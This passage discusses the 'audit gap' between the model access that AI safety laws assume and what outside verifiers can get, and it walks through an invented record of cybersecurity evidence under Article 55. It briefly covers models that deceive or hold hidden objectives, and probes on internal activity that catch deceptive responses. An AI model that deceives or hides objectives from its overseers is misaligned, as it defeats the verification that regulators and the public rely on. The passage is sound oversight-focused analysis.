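Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, call the resulting mismatch the "audit gap". They rank access on a five-level scale that starts with testing a model's behaviour, then adds documents, and then partial and full access to the model's internal workings. For each law or guideline they compare two levels:

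- *A* is the access that the evidence accepted under the law assumes.
- *V* is the access that independent verifiers can routinely get.

The gap is how far *V* falls below *A*, if at all. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that verifiers can partly check the claims under Article 55, and that carefully controlled access could close the rest of the gap. They rate California's SB 53 as worse because they think its claims about catastrophic risk presume access that verifiers don't currently have.

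Access to a model's internal workings can reveal things its answers don't. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99% of its deceptive responses, with a false positive rate of 1%. They propose a voluntary trial in which a company would use three kinds of evidence from inside its model to support a specific claim, such as that the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. An outside verifier would try to reproduce the evidence in a secure computing environment and publish the outcome, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Seth and Sankarapu think parts of this would work today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet on the largest ones.

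Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model and to assess and mitigate the model's risks. One can object that this doesn't require proof that the model has no hidden objectives, and that a provider may be able to do it properly while remaining uncertain. Seth and Sankarapu accept part of this objection. They separate what would satisfy a law from what an outsider could verify, and acknowledge that their ratings involve judgement. The audit gap is therefore a poor measure of compliance, but it is a good reason for caution about a provider's safety claims.

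Seth and Sankarapu discuss another objection, that good behavioural tests combined with a safety case give regulators enough to act on, as they do in aviation. They agree for claims that testers can break into measurable parts, such as how often a model fails under a known attack. But they reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail far better than anyone understands how advanced AI models fail. That reply is persuasive for hidden objectives, but less so for duties such as incident reporting, where the evidence is in the company's files and not in the model.

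Seth and Sankarapu based *V*, published in May 2026, on the voluntary access that testing organisations had in 2024 and 2025. In July, the European Commission adopted detailed rules for demanding weights, source code and employee-level access. These rules narrow the legal part of the gap for the Commission and the experts it appoints, who still need methods that work on the largest models. Everyone else still depends on the company's permission for access.

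### A worked record for cybersecurity

Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Reviewers in other industries already know how to check access logs and storage systems, so inspected evidence is easier to get for cybersecurity than for claims about a model's hidden objectives. The record below separates five kinds of evidence. The company and findings are invented.

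| Entry | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The framework of 1 September 2026 has passages on protecting model weights and on securing data centres | The framework addresses both parts of the duty |
| Specificity | "Two people must approve every copy of the weights." "We maintain appropriate physical security." | A reviewer can test the rule on copying, but not the statement on physical security |
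| Reported implementation | The system card of 10 September states that two people approved every copy of this model's weights | The company reports that it followed the rule for this model |
| Outside corroboration | An ISO 27001 certificate covers the company's offices but not the data centre that stores the weights | An outside body found that security management at the offices met the standard |
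| Inspected practice | A reviewer chose 30 of the 400 copies in the log at random and found two approvals for each | The sampled copies followed the rule |

The entries shouldn't be added up into a score, because a strong result in one doesn't make up for a missing result in another. The certificate, for example, doesn't confirm the system card, because it concerns different premises and doesn't mention the rule on copying.

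The last entry is the strongest. It allows the reviewer to be fairly confident that violations among the logged copies were not common, but not that there were none. If 40 of the 400 logged copies had lacked a second approval, a random sample of 30 would have included at least one of them about 96% of the time. If only 20 had lacked it, the sample would have missed all of them about one time in five.

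The log may also be incomplete. An engineer who bypassed the approval system might have left no entry, and sampling more entries would not reveal that copy. To find it, the reviewer would have to search the storage systems for weights and compare the results with the log.

A conclusion that stays within this evidence might read:

> The company's framework of 1 September 2026 addresses the security of its model and data centres. Its rule on copying model weights is specific, but its statement on physical security is too general to test. The company reports that two people approved every copy of this model's weights. A reviewer found both approvals for all 30 copies sampled from a log of 400, but did not search for unlogged copies. An ISO 27001 certificate covers the company's offices but not the data centre. Nobody inspected the data centre's physical security, and this review did not assess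 whether the company's security is adequate.

The record doesn't support a finding that the company complies with Article 55(1)(d). The Act requires the protection to be adequate, and none of the five entries shows whether it is. Security experts would have to judge whether two approvals, along with the company's other measures, would stop the attackers it is likely to face.

The wording should change with the findings. If one of the 30 copies had carried only one approval, the last entry would read "29 of 30", and the reviewer should mark the system card's statement about "every copy" as contradicted. If nobody had been allowed to inspect the log, the entry should read "not examined" instead of "failed".

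The same entries help sort evidence about real companies. Anthropic's ISO 27001 certificate belongs under outside corroboration, with its scope and date. Homewood and colleagues also report that OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security controls. That commitment belongs under coverage, and a reader should record outside corroboration only after an auditor has reported what it examined and found.
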